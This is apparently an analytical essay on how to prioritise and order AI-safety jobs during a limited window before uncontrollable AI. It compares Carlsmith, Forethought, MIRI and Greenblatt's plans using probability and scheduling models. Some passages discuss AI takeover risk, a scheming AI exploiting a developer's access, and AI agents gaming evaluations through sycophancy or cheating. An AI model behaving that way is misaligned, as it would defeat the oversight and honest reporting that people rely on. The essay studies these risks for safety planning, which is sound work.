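- Epistemic tools help people see what is coming and judge it well. They include forecasting systems, fact-checkers, and AI that helps with moral and philosophical questions.
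- Coordination tools help groups reach agreements and keep them. An AI negotiator could search through many possible deals and handle each side's secrets in confidence. Other tools could verify treaties, or show that nobody is building a dangerous weapon without exposing much else about them.
- Risk-targeted tools deal with particular dangers. They include automated safety research, better information security, and screening and monitoring for pathogens.

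The clusters correspond to the three things people have to do about any large danger: recognise it, agree on a response and carry it out. Forethought admits that a small group might use the coordination tools to seize power and keep it. Tools that make commitments binding might also help someone extort others with credible threats, or they might lock in humanity's choices before it knows enough to choose well.

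In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposes that governments build an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions they would need to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. The team then favours an international halt, possibly lasting decades, until researchers can justify confidence that continuing is safe. The team doesn't speak for MIRI as a whole, but the approach MIRI's leaders favour would also need a long halt, because they think people should become smarter before attempting technical alignment.

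| Source | What comes first | What gets less | Belief behind the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Automated alignment research | General improvements in health, wealth and institutions | AI can probably do useful alignment research before it can take over. |
| Forethought | Tools for judgement, for coordination and against particular risks | Detailed questions about superintelligence and the far future | Far more help from AI will probably arrive before people need those answers. |
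| Greenblatt and Larsen | Safety research, then buying time | Defences for the wider world | A company with a short lead will have to hand off soon. |
| MIRI | The ability to halt AI development, and smarter people before alignment work | Alignment research by AI | Researchers are not on course to solve alignment in time. |

Carlsmith and Forethought differ less than this suggests, since each includes most of what the other recommends. They would disagree most about how to use the next spare month of AI labour, and the right choice depends on what is holding safety back. Alignment research is more useful if developers are willing to build safe successors but don't know how, while tools for reaching agreements are more useful if developers know how but race ahead anyway. The little evidence available supports both explanations. Former members of OpenAI's Superalignment team say it ran short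 of chips that the company had promised, which is a failure of will. But agents still do poorly at open-ended research, so even a willing company would lack good answers to many alignment questions.

Greenblatt and Larsen give low priority to hardening the world against rogue AI, for example with better cybersecurity and defences against biological weapons. The company in their plan has only a short lead, so it would soon have to hand over to AI much more capable than people. Defences that take years to spread would matter for only a short part of the time before the handover, so Greenblatt and Larsen would do only the easiest of this work. They think such defences would matter more if governments cooperated more. Carlsmith, who doesn't assume such a short lead, counts this work as a substantial part of safety progress.

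MIRI's team doubts defensive technology for another reason. It thinks some weapons, including biological ones, are much easier to make than to defend against. If so, more time wouldn't make the defences sufficient. So whether pathogen defences deserve a large share of the window depends on how long they would be in use and on whether they can work at all. Whether they can work varies with the kind of defence. A better vaccine may come too late for a fast attack, but refusing to synthesise dangerous DNA can prevent some attacks from starting.

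The disagreement with MIRI's leaders is more basic: whether the AI available during the window can help with alignment at all. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, published in 2022, Yudkowsky argues that ordinary science could solve alignment given a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he thinks people are not on course to solve it in time and on the first try that matters, because a failure with sufficiently powerful AI would leave nobody to try again. If he is right, more research by AI of doubtful quality won't help much, and people need either more time or better minds.

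Carlsmith replies that MIRI would be giving up the most powerful tool available before anyone has seriously tried to use it. He accepts that this may turn out to be right but thinks the present objections are too weak to justify it. Recent experiments partly support him. Chen and colleagues' agents did some alignment research without people first making a great breakthrough, but only on small models and on faults that a computer could score. MIRI's leaders are worried about systems far more capable than people, where a mistake may not show up in any test, and success on small models is weak evidence about such systems.

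Despite their disagreements, Carlsmith, Forethought, Greenblatt and Larsen, and MIRI's governance team all want better ways to monitor AI development and verify agreements to limit it. Carlsmith wants time for AI to do safety research, while MIRI's leaders want time to make people smarter, and the same inspections could serve both goals. Much of the legal and institutional work doesn't need AI, so governments could begin it before anyone settles whether AI can do good alignment research. Even MIRI's governance team asks, among its roughly 400 research questions, what safety research a US national project should give to AI once AI can automate it.

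### One decisive act or many contributions

Yudkowsky argues that once one developer can build powerful AI, others will be able to build it within three months to two years, and one of them will destroy the world unless somebody stops them all. The first developer would therefore need an AI powerful enough to stop the others. MIRI's writers hoped it would do so through a single task, called a pivotal act. Yudkowsky thinks nobody has named a pivotal act that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out. If none exists, all the safety work in the window has to prepare for one very dangerous task.

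In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano still thinks powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that there may be no clear warning that everyone accepts. But in the passage Carlsmith draws on for his objection to pivotal acts, he writes that the risk can fall greatly without any single act being pivotal, and that searching for such an act leads to unrealistic ideas of what AI laboratories should do. Smaller contributions could include better alignment methods, tests that persuade governments, and agreements that slow the least careful developers.

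The difference affects how bad it is to miss one job. Suppose twenty contributions each remove 5% of whatever risk remains. Together they leave 0.95^20, or about 36%, of the original risk. If one fails, about 38% remains. But if everything depends on one act, its failure leaves all the risk in place. Christiano's view therefore favours spreading effort over several jobs, while Yudkowsky's favours putting nearly all of it into one.

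This arithmetic assumes that the contributions don't all fail for the same reason. Better alignment methods and better tests don't help if a developer ignores them, and one such developer might be enough to cause a disaster. Yudkowsky's argument is most persuasive here, because many small improvements may not change what the most careless developer does. Christiano's argument needs at least some contributions that affect every developer, such as enforceable limits on chips or agreements between governments.

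*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that many institutions could reach a decisive result together, without a decisive act by any one of them. They would have to solve many coordination problems, and the essay doesn't claim that they will. Aiming for a joint effort also seems safer for relations between AI laboratories and armed forces. A government that learned of a company's plan to stop all other AI projects by itself would have good reason to see the company as a threat. It might attack or seize the company's project, or speed up its own AI work, and the plan would then have shortened the window before the company acted on it.

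## How the expected length changes the choice of jobs

A job may be suited to this period and still be a bad use of it, because the period may end before the job is finished. How much that matters depends on whether the job is useful before it is complete. If AI searches a company's software for weaknesses and people repair each one as it turns up, the company gets somewhat safer every week, and stopping halfway loses only the benefit of the remaining repairs. Other jobs are useful only once they are complete. A brain emulation that is 90% finished can't do any research, and a half-built test for scheming can't help anyone decide whether to release a model.

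### A window that could close in any month

The simplest model of an uncertain end gives the window the same chance of closing in every month that it is still open. If its mean length is *M* and a job takes time *T*, then

chance of finishing the job = e^(−*T*/*M*)

where e is about 2.72. Only the ratio of the two times matters. A job that takes as long as the mean window has a 37% chance, and one that takes a third as long has a 72% chance.

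For a job that pays steadily, the useful figure is the share of its full value that people can expect to get before the window closes:

expected share = (*M*/*T*) × (1 − e^(−*T*/*M*))

| Job | Mean of 6 months | Mean of 36 months | Mean of 120 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months, pays only when complete | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Four years, pays only when complete | 0.0003 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Four years, pays steadily (expected share) | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

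The three-month job has a decent chance of success in every column. The four-year job is about 2,000 times more likely to succeed in the longest window than in the shortest, so whether to start it depends almost entirely on how long the planner expects the window to last. If the same four years of work produced its value steadily, people could expect about an eighth of that value even from a six-month window.

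These chances leave out what else people could do with four years, such as sixteen three-month jobs one after another. In a window with a mean length of six months, they would finish about 1.5 of the sixteen on average, so the four-year job would have to be worth about 4,600 times as much as one short job to be the better choice. It would have to be worth 32 times as much if the mean were 36 months, and 19 times if the mean were ten years. Even if the window were certain to stay open, the figure would be 16, because the long job takes as much time as sixteen short ones. With a mean of ten years, the risk of closure therefore raises the figure only a little.

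Planners can also redesign a job to deliver its value in stages or take less time. If a four-year project delivered a quarter of its value at the end of each year, people could expect 47% of its value instead of 26% when the period has a mean length of 36 months. Halving the time a job takes changes its chance of success to the square root of the old one. With a mean of 36 months, that raises the four-year job's chance from 26% to 51%, but with a mean of six months, it raises it only to about 2%.

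Work that lengthens the window also helps some jobs more than others. In this model, adding a month to the window's mean length helps most with jobs that take about as long as that mean, because much shorter jobs will probably succeed anyway and much longer ones will probably still fail. Doubling the mean from six months to twelve raises the three-month job's chance of success from 61% to 78%, but the four-year job still has only about a 2% chance.

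### Deadlines and rising danger

If the chance of the window closing stays constant over time, its expected remaining length is the same whether it opened two years ago or this morning. That is hard to believe if AI keeps becoming more capable.

At the opposite extreme, people know exactly when the window will close. A job then either fits or doesn't, and people can safely plan work right up to the date. A more realistic assumption lies in between. Suppose the chance of closing in a given month rises in proportion to the time since the window opened, as it might if AI advanced steadily and each advance added the same amount of danger. The formula becomes

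chance of finishing the job = e^(−0.785 × (*T*/*M*)²)

where the factor 0.785 keeps the mean length at *M*.

| Job and mean length of the window | Constant rate | Rising rate | Known deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months, mean of 6 months | 0.61 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Three months, mean of 36 months | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Four years, mean of 36 months | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Four years, mean of 120 months | 0.67 | 0.88 | 1 |

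A more predictable end to the window raises the chance of success for jobs that are short compared with the window, but lowers it for jobs much longer than the mean, which can succeed only if the window lasts unexpectedly long. With a mean window of 36 months, a six-year job has a 14% chance of success if the rate at which the window closes is constant, and a 4% chance if that rate rises over time.

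When the rate of closing rises over time, the starting date matters too. In a window with a mean length of 36 months, a one-year job that starts when the window opens has a 92% chance of finishing in time. If the window is still open two years later, a one-year job started then has a 65% chance. With a constant rate, the chance would be 72% on either date. If AI progress accelerates, the rate would rise more steeply than in this example, and a late start would reduce the chance of finishing by more.

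A deal between governments could lower the rate, but the rate might still rise as the deal aged. In the scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, gives several reasons why they can't delay it for as long as they like. The agreement may fall apart. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades, but by Alexander's count the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. One side may also have hidden about 1.5% of its AI chips, and the *AI 2040* team calculates that a secret project would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, inspectors can no longer find every project.

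A political collapse could come in any year. If the chance were 5% a year, an agreement would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. The dangers from hidden chips and cheaper training are small at first but grow. A planner with a ten-year agreement should therefore start the long jobs at once, since the later years are the most likely to be lost.

Planners usually don't know the mean length either, so they should average a job's chance of success over the possible means instead of calculating it from the average length. Suppose means of six months and ten years are equally likely. The average length is 63 months, which would give the three-month job a 95% chance and the four-year job a 47% chance. Averaging the chances gives the correct figures, 79% and 34%, so relying on the average length makes both jobs look safer than they are.

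### Plans A to D

Greenblatt's plans from October 2025 set what people attempt according to how much time political will could secure. In Plan C, for example, the leading company uses its whole lead to reach a handoff that he says may be "janky".

| Plan | Political will assumed | Time for safety work | What people attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About ten years | Extensive safety work during a slow, controlled rise in AI capability |
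| B | The US government secures a lead | One to three years | Concentrated safety work before rivals catch up |
| C | The leading company will spend its own lead | Two to nine months | Work on misalignment, then a rapid handoff |
| D | A small team inside the company has little support | Almost none | Getting safety research out of AI with few chips, and preparing a handoff that is plausibly safe |

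The windows in the first table correspond roughly to these plans. A mean of six months falls inside Plan C's range, 36 months is the top of Plan B's, and 120 months is Plan A's. So a four-year job that is useful only when complete is likely to finish in time in Plan A, unlikely to in Plan B even with the most favourable timing, and has almost no chance in Plan C. The team in Plan D can still work while the company races ahead, but it can't ask the company to wait for a result, so it should choose jobs that produce useful results steadily or finish within weeks.

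Greenblatt estimated the risk of AI takeover at 7% in Plan A, about 45% in Plan D, and 75% in Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. These figures are one researcher's judgement, and in less than a year he raised Plan A to about 19% while leaving Plan D near 45%. A change that large is a good reason not to rely on the exact numbers, though the order of the plans stayed the same.

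Eli Lifland, his co-author on *AI 2040*, made similar estimates in a supplement to the scenario, summarised in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). Lifland's versions of the plans differ somewhat; in his Plan B, for instance, the United States sabotages China's AI programme to gain time. He also estimated how long AI would take to get from automating coding to being able to take over under each plan, if the plan began in early 2029.

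| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| A | About 6 years | 28% |
| B | About 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| C | About 1.1 years | 60% |
| D | About 1 year | 75% |

Lifland is far from confident in the precise figures but confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. Judging by his figures, time seems to be only part of the difference between the plans. Plan C lasts about five weeks longer than Plan D, yet he puts its risk 15 percentage points lower, and five weeks can't explain much of that. Most of the improvement presumably comes from the company giving safety work more of its chips and staff during the year it would have had anyway.

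Plan A allows the most time but is one of the least likely plans. According to Hamamoto, five of the scenario's authors put its chance at 3 to 15% and the chance of Plan D at 25 to 50%. If Plans A and B each have a 10% chance, a four-year job has about a 9% chance of finishing in time (0.1 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 0.26), because Plans C and D contribute almost nothing. A job that needs Plan A's ten years may still be worth doing, but only if it is valuable enough to justify the small chance of getting that much time.

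This helps to explain why Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, although Plan A is far safer. The alternative is to make Plan A more likely, and the gains from the two approaches are similar. Using his later risk figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A cuts the overall risk by 0.26 points. If Plan D has a 40% chance of happening, lowering the risk under it from 45% to 44% cuts the overall risk by 0.4 points. The better choice depends on which change is easier to make. An engineer at an AI company can probably do more to improve Plan D, while a diplomat can probably do more to raise the chance of Plan A.

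### Brain emulation as a test case

Whole brain emulation is the clearest example of a job whose value depends on the length of the window. In their roadmap, Greenblatt and Larsen guess, with very low confidence, that people could achieve it within three to five years of having fairly powerful AI. That would take huge amounts of AI labour, spending that might grow to trillions of dollars, and a government using its legal powers to speed up the project. They call emulation very hard in Plan B and almost hopeless in Plan C.

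The simple model gives the same result. If the window lasts six months on average, a three-year project has a 0.2% chance of finishing in time and a five-year project has almost none. With a mean of 36 months, the chances are 37% and 19%, and with a mean of ten years, they are 74% and 61%. These figures assume that the project would succeed given enough time, and nobody knows whether it would.

A study of whether emulation is feasible might take only three months, so people could finish it in most windows. But the result is useful only if the window may last for years. A company in Plan C would have no time to carry out an emulation project, so it would do better to spend the three months on something else, unless the result might persuade governments to secure more time.

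### Work that needs time to grow

The question of which work to do when predates the current forecasts. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked which kinds of work on dangers that could destroy humanity or its future people should do early and which late.

In Ord's view, people are bad at foreseeing what will matter years from now. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may find that a different kind matters more, or that ordinary researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

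There are still four reasons to do some work early. Changing direction helps more the sooner people do it. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer if they come early. Work that attracts money or people can lead to far more work later, and Ord suggested that an hour spent on growth or on finding a better direction might be worth ten times as much as usual. Some research also has many steps that people can't do in parallel, though he was least sure how much this mattered. He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and leave most research on specific dangers for the decades after that.

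That advice assumed plenty of time. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. A short window reverses much of the advice. People working in the window can study the AI that worries them, so they can better judge what work is needed. The window may also close before the people they recruit can contribute.

The model of an uncertain end shows how long a window growth needs. If resources grow at a continuous rate *g*, they are e^(*gt*) times as large after time *t*, but the chance that the window is still open is e^(−*t*/*M*). Waiting to use them raises their expected value only if

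*g* > 1/*M*

*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a rough research note, estimates that the effective altruism community, which works on AI risk among other causes, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. Growth of 25% a year is worth waiting for only if the window's mean length is more than about four and a half years, and growth of 10% only if it is more than about ten and a half. By this measure, building up a field is a poor use of any window shorter than Plan A's. This does not apply to recruiting reviewers who can start next month, which is closer to buying labour than to growing a field.

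### The case for planning for a short window

Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) gives a reason to pay more attention to early dangers than their probability alone suggests. If AI arrives early, only the people working now can help make it safe, so each of them matters more than if it arrives late, when many others will have had time to contribute.

His argument depends on how extra work pays off. When people have very little idea how hard a problem is, the difficulty might be anywhere across several orders of magnitude, so each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of solving it. The value of one more unit of work is then proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is all the work that people will do on the problem before they need the answer. Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years later:

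value of work for early AI / value of work for late AI = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × (total work if late / total work if early)

The relevance factor accounts for what Ord calls nearsightedness. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, and the medians gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3. Work aimed at early AI was therefore about three times as valuable as work aimed at late AI, although early AI seemed much less likely. The estimates varied widely, with total work put at 1.4 to 30 times as large if AI came late as if it came early. Cotton-Barratt noted that using a different person's figures might reverse the answer.

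The formula also assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt built a second model in which the total work on each problem grows exponentially, so that a 1% increase now is still a 1% increase when people need the answer. The value of the increase depends on how much work people have done so far. Multiplying the medians, 0.22 and 3, gives 0.66, which makes work for late AI about one and a half times as valuable as work for early AI. He expected the truth to lie between the two models and leaned slightly towards more work on early AI.

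Both models are about the date when AI arrives, but the reasoning also applies to the length of the window. Suppose a short window has a 20% chance and a long one 80%, and people would do ten times as much safety work in the long one. If the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the total, another researcher-year for the short window is worth 2.5 times as much as one for the long window (0.2/0.8 × 10). As Cotton-Barratt warned, the result is sensitive to how quickly returns diminish. If the value is instead inversely proportional to the square root of the total, the ratio is about 0.8, and the long window is the better target.

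This argument also fails for jobs that can't be finished in a short window however many people join in, because it assumes that each extra bit of effort improves the odds. If the window is six months and there are few other helpers, three-month jobs become more valuable, but a four-year project is still not worth starting.

Cotton-Barratt suggests separate efforts for early and late AI instead of one strategy for both. If the jobs are equally valuable and his assumption about returns holds, effort is best divided in proportion to each job's chance of finishing in time. Given a three-month job and a four-year job, the short job should get about 78% of the effort if the window's mean length is three years, and 59% if it is ten years. If the mean is six months, the short job should get practically all of it. He also thought people would be reluctant to prepare for early AI, since anyone who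 spends twenty years on an unlikely danger will probably look foolish afterwards.

### Whether effort changes more in long scenarios

*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* challenges the preference for early scenarios. It compares how much a given effort would change the outcome if AI research were fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each date is. More time lets money, staff and knowledge accumulate. Later automation would probably also mean slower progress afterwards, and therefore a longer period with human-level AI that people can control. But by then governments and others would be doing more unprompted, and the overall risk would probably be lower, which leaves less for any one person to improve.

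The note's more original argument is that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future afterwards is better. Its two authors each estimated the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and then reasoning well about what to do, and multiplied these together. One got 0.21 if AI research is automated in 2027 and 0.27 if it is automated in 2035, and the other got 0.044 and 0.068. On these figures, preventing a takeover is worth about 30 to 50% more in the 2035 case. Someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should work on the 2027 case instead only if they could lower the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

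That is a small correction compared with Cotton-Barratt's. With probability left out, the medians in his first model made an hour of work 15 times as valuable if AI came early, and dividing by 1.5 still leaves ten. In his growth model the factor was only three, which would fall to two. Both results are rough, because one of the note's authors describes several of the inputs as "illegible guesses", and the two authors' results for the same year differ by a factor of three to five. The note also favours 2035 over 2045, partly because authoritarian governments are expected to have more influence by 2045, so a longer wait isn't always better by its measure either.

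In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argued that people should plan for the whole range of dates when AI might transform the world. His median was 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks governments and universities should prepare more for early AI, but people who already work on AI risk may be betting on early AI rather than only hedging against it. Some of the most valuable projects, such as founding a research field or writing a book, pay off only after years. He wasn't sure he should write his book *The Precipice*, because AI might have arrived too soon, but he is glad he did.

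His book shows that a long job can be worthwhile, but one success is weak evidence of the odds when he started. AI forecasts also give much earlier dates now than when he wrote it. Even so, a planner who gives a long window a 20% chance should account for it, especially when considering jobs that can't be finished unless they start early.

The choice also depends on what a person has to offer. The note recommends that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now concentrate on short timelines, where skilled people are likely to be scarcer than money. It advises funders to plan more for 2035, since a new organisation can't usefully spend billions of dollars in a few months. A longer period with controlled AI would also let funders buy far more research labour from AI than they could get by hiring people, although people would still have to check the results.

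## In what order to do the jobs

The order of jobs matters when they compete for the same limited resources or when one needs another's result. Two research projects that need the same reviewers or chips can't both go at full speed. But if diplomats work on a treaty while engineers protect a data centre, neither group delays the other, so both should start immediately.

When jobs need the same limited resource, finishing one before starting the next is usually better than doing both together. Suppose one job would occupy all the reviewers for six months and another for two. If they split their time equally, the short job is ready after four months and the long one after eight. If they do the short job first, it is ready after two months, and the long one is still ready after eight. Splitting makes sense if one job can't keep everyone busy, for instance because reviewers have to wait for an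 experiment to finish.

### Scoring independent jobs

Suppose again that the window has the same chance of closing in every month, so that people finish a job of length *T* with a chance of e^(−*T*/*M*), where *M* is the window's mean length. Job 1 is worth *v*₁ and takes *T*₁, and job 2 is worth *v*₂ and takes *T*₂. Doing job 1 first has an expected value of

*v*₁e^(−*T*₁/*M*) + *v*₂e^(−(*T*₁+*T*₂)/*M*)

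and doing job 2 first has an expected value of

*v*₂e^(−*T*₂/*M*) + *v*₁e^(−(*T*₁+*T*₂)/*M*)

Job 1 should go first if the top line is larger. Rearranging that condition puts everything about job 1 on one side and everything about job 2 on the other, so a planner can give each job its own score:

score = *v* e^(−*T*/*M*) / (1 − e^(−*T*/*M*))

The job with the highest score goes first, and a longer list runs from highest score to lowest. If two neighbouring jobs are in the wrong order, swapping them raises the total and doesn't change when any other job finishes, so the best order has no such pair.

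Scheduling theorists call this the weighted discounted shortest processing time rule. Weber proves it with the same swap in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, for rewards that shrink by a fixed percentage each period. The same mathematics applies here because discounting the future is equivalent to facing a random end date, as Shwartz (2021) explains in *Death and Discounting*. A reward that shrinks by 10% a month has the same expected value as one that people have a 10% chance of losing each month.

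Suppose jobs X and Y need the same reviewers. Job X has a value of 10 and takes six months, and job Y has a value of 3 and takes two months.

| | Mean window of 6 months | Mean window of 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| Score of X | 5.8 | 95.1 |
| Score of Y | 7.6 | 88.5 |
| Expected value if X goes first | 4.47 | 11.67 |
| Expected value if Y goes first | 4.79 | 11.65 |

Y should go first in the short window and X in the long one. The better order changes at a mean window length of just under 20 months. Choosing the wrong order loses about 7% of the expected value in the short window but only 0.2% in the long one, so a planner who can't tell which window it is should start with Y.

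In a very long window, the score becomes proportional to value divided by time. X is then worth 1.67 a month and Y 1.5. Ranking jobs this way is Smith's ratio rule, which *Elements of Scheduling* (2020) proves for jobs that lose the same amount of value with each month of delay. A planner with years to spare can use this ratio, but in a short window the ratio gives too much priority to long jobs.

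People should also be slow to abandon a job they have started. X was initially expected to take six months, so Y should have gone first. But once the reviewers have spent a month on X, the five months left give it a score of 7.7, slightly higher than Y's. They should then finish X unless they learn something new about either job.

People who know when the window will close should use a different method. If it will close after eight months, they can finish both jobs, and the order makes no difference. If it will close after seven, they can finish only one, and they should choose X because it is worth more. Y's advantage in the short window comes from people not knowing when it will close.

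### What people learn along the way

A planner who doesn't know the window's mean length gets evidence about it as time passes. Suppose means of six and 60 months are equally likely at first. The planner should then do Y before X, because the wrong order does more harm if the window is short. But every month that the window stays open makes the longer mean more likely, and after about 18 months a planner who still has both jobs to do should put X first. More generally, Shwartz points out that combining several discount rates describes a planner with partial information, not a process that runs on several time scales.

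People also learn about a job as they do it, and may find that a research project is a dead end. The Gittins index, the main subject of Weber's talk, extends the score to projects like this. It is the expected discounted value of a project divided by the expected discounted time spent on it, assuming that people stop at the best moment.

Suppose a project is worth 10, takes six months and has a 50% chance of working, and the window lasts six months on average. If people find out only at the end whether the project worked, its score is 2.9. If a test after one month shows whether it will work, they can drop a failure five months earlier, and the score rises to 4.7. The project is no more likely to succeed, but it wastes less of the reviewers' time when it fails. Researchers can therefore move a project up the list by doing the part most likely to fail first.

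The index also gives some preference to options that people know little about. In one of Weber's examples, one drug has worked for two of five patients and another for six of 13. With a discount of 10% per patient, doctors should try the first drug next, by a very small margin, even though its estimated success rate is lower (43% against 47%), because it has more chance of being much better than estimated. A new alignment method that agents have tried only a few times should get similar preference, though less in a shorter window, because people would have less time to use what they learnt.

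All these results assume that a job doesn't change while it waits. But AI keeps improving, so a job may take less time if it is done later. If X would take only three months once people had finished Y, Y should go first even in the long window, where the expected value would be 12.1, compared with 11.7 for starting with X. A planner should therefore estimate how long each job would take later as well as now.

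### Jobs that make other jobs possible

Security, testing and elicitation produce little by themselves but affect almost all later work. Judging them only by what they produce directly would be a serious mistake, because it would put them near the bottom of the list.

If one job can't start without another, a planner can score the pair as a single job. Suppose X needs a month of preparation. The preparation and X together are worth 10 and take seven months, so they score 81 in the long window. Y scores 88.5, so it now goes first in that window too.

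Preparation that helps several jobs should come much earlier. Suppose a month spent on elicitation would halve the time needed for each of X and Y. Doing it last would gain nothing, but in the short window, doing it first raises the total expected value from 4.79 to 6.50. It would still be worth doing first if it took almost three months.

Security has to come early because a developer that puts thousands of AI copies to work usually gives them access to its code, chips and research. A thief or a scheming AI could exploit that access, and better security afterwards wouldn't undo the damage. A developer that waits for adequate security before large-scale use loses some AI labour, but can usually make up for it later.

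Developers should also build tests of AI work before they use AI on a large scale. In most fields, later experiments or real-world failures expose mistakes that researchers missed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that alignment researchers can't safely rely on this. A developer that trusts an overly optimistic safety assessment may discover the error only when an AI it can't stop misbehaves. If the developer builds its tests after its agents have produced thousands of results, people must also recheck every result to decide which to keep.

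Developers can start using AI before the preparations are complete. They can run a few copies under close supervision, have them help build the tests and fix weaknesses in the developers' own security, and add more copies as the tests and security improve.

Extending the window helps every job that comes afterwards. Suppose a two-month effort would raise the mean time left in the short window from six months to twelve, and needs the same people as X and Y.

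| Order | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Y, then X, with no attempt to buy time | 4.79 |
| Y, then buying time, then X | 5.26 |
| Buying time, then Y, then X | 5.50 |

Buying time first is best if the effort is sure to succeed. If its chance of success is below about 61%, it is better to skip it and do Y and X. But buying time through an agreement between governments mostly requires diplomats, lawyers and chip engineers, who couldn't have reviewed alignment research. Their work can therefore go on alongside the other jobs, in which case even a modest chance of success may justify it.

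### Whether alignment has to come first

Some critics think alignment has to come before all the other jobs. In *The Compendium*, a long argument about the risk of extinction from AI, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues object to plans that use AI to solve alignment in stages. They argue, in a charge Carlsmith quotes, that such plans make an "ordering error", because people need alignment before they can use AI safely and effectively. They also complain that these plans never include the work needed to solve alignment. In their view, the plans assume the problem gets solved along the way, but nobody has proposed how, beyond saying that unaligned AIs will help.

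If they are right, changing the order of the jobs can't make the plan work, because the job that has to come first is the one people wanted AI to do.

The approach they criticise is common. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* calls it "alignment bootstrapping" and finds it in the plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and in independent plans by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research.

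Defenders of bootstrapping can reply that "safely" and "effectively" each require much less than a full solution. Countermeasures can make an early AI safe to use even if nobody knows its goals. People can also get useful work from it by starting with research they know how to check. The first round then needs only as much alignment as people can achieve without AI help. In later rounds the AI's work gets harder to judge, but people have more AI labour to help them judge it.

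This answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't guarantee that every round will succeed. If each generation of AI has a 95% chance of being as trustworthy as the one before, the chance that people can still trust the AI after five generations is 77%. If the chance at each step is 99%, that figure rises to 95%. A developer therefore needs good evidence at each step, and Leahy and colleagues are right that a promise of help from AI isn't evidence. But they haven't shown that the whole problem has to be solved before AI can do any of the work.

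AI could also help with alignment research without being good enough to finish it. Carlsmith notes that research by weaker AI could produce evidence that neither people nor AI are on course to solve the problem, which might persuade governments to stop or to invest in making people smarter. A plan that failed in this way would be far less dangerous than one that only seemed to succeed.

*Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* questions whether companies will use AI for alignment research at all. An AI that can do this research can probably also improve the company's next product. Product work brings in money sooner, so a company may not choose the order that is best for safety.

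### Why safety research may be automated late

Even a company that wanted to put alignment first might find that its AI was ready for other work sooner. Carlsmith calls this "uneven capability arrival". The main reason to expect it is that developers find it easier to automate work that they can evaluate.

Suppose a developer wants an agent to improve how well a language model predicts text from the internet. The agent proposes a change to the training method, and a computer trains a small model with it and measures the prediction error. The developer can reward the agent for every improvement and repeat this thousands of times. There is no comparable number for whether a safety assessment is right. If the developer rewards the agent for assessments that reviewers like, it may learn to appeal to their biases, known as sycophancy. It might also cheat, or produce work so unfamiliar that reviewers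 don't know how to judge it.

Mistakes also tend to do less harm in capabilities research. Carlsmith writes that researchers can retry a failed training run, but may not get a second chance if the case for an AI's safety has a critical flaw. A company can therefore let AI take over capabilities research while the AI still makes many errors, but safety research requires a more reliable AI.

Capabilities researchers also need judgement about which experiments to run, and an AI that planned how to build more powerful systems could flatter its readers too. Poor evaluation would then slow both kinds of research. Work in some sciences is also hard to judge because experiments are difficult. Carlsmith's examples are neuroscience, where researchers have limited access to the brain, and economics, where they often can't run controlled experiments. But alignment researchers can run many experiments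 on language models, so AI should be able to automate a large part of their field fairly early.

He would therefore automate experimental alignment research first and use its results to make conceptual research easier to evaluate. Until then, people should do much of the conceptual work themselves.

Developers could instead train AI on tasks with clear scores until its general ability carried over to conceptual work. But Carlsmith warns that this might require much more powerful systems, which would be more likely to scheme. AI would then become good at conceptual work only after people could no longer use it safely.

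### Bringing a remedy forward

The order in which AI gains its abilities isn't fixed. Forethought suggests several ways to make a useful tool available earlier:

- Data: people can collect examples of good work, including the notes and conversations that led to it, and devise ways to score the task. For a tool that helps leaders to avoid bad decisions, they might collect known mistakes.
- Scaffolding: programmers can build software around a model that gives it tools and guides it through a task. The next model may make this software obsolete, but the work is still worthwhile if it helps at a critical time.
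- Computing power: once AI does research, the fields that get the most chips will advance fastest, so it helps to win over the people who allocate them before that happens.
- Adoption: a tool may work but go unused because it is awkward, untrusted or unable to keep secrets. People can fix these problems before the model is good enough.

Forethought doesn't expect anyone to bring an important tool forward by decades. For tools with obvious commercial value, the gain may be only weeks or months, because companies are already building them. For tools that few people would pay for, it could be many months or even years.

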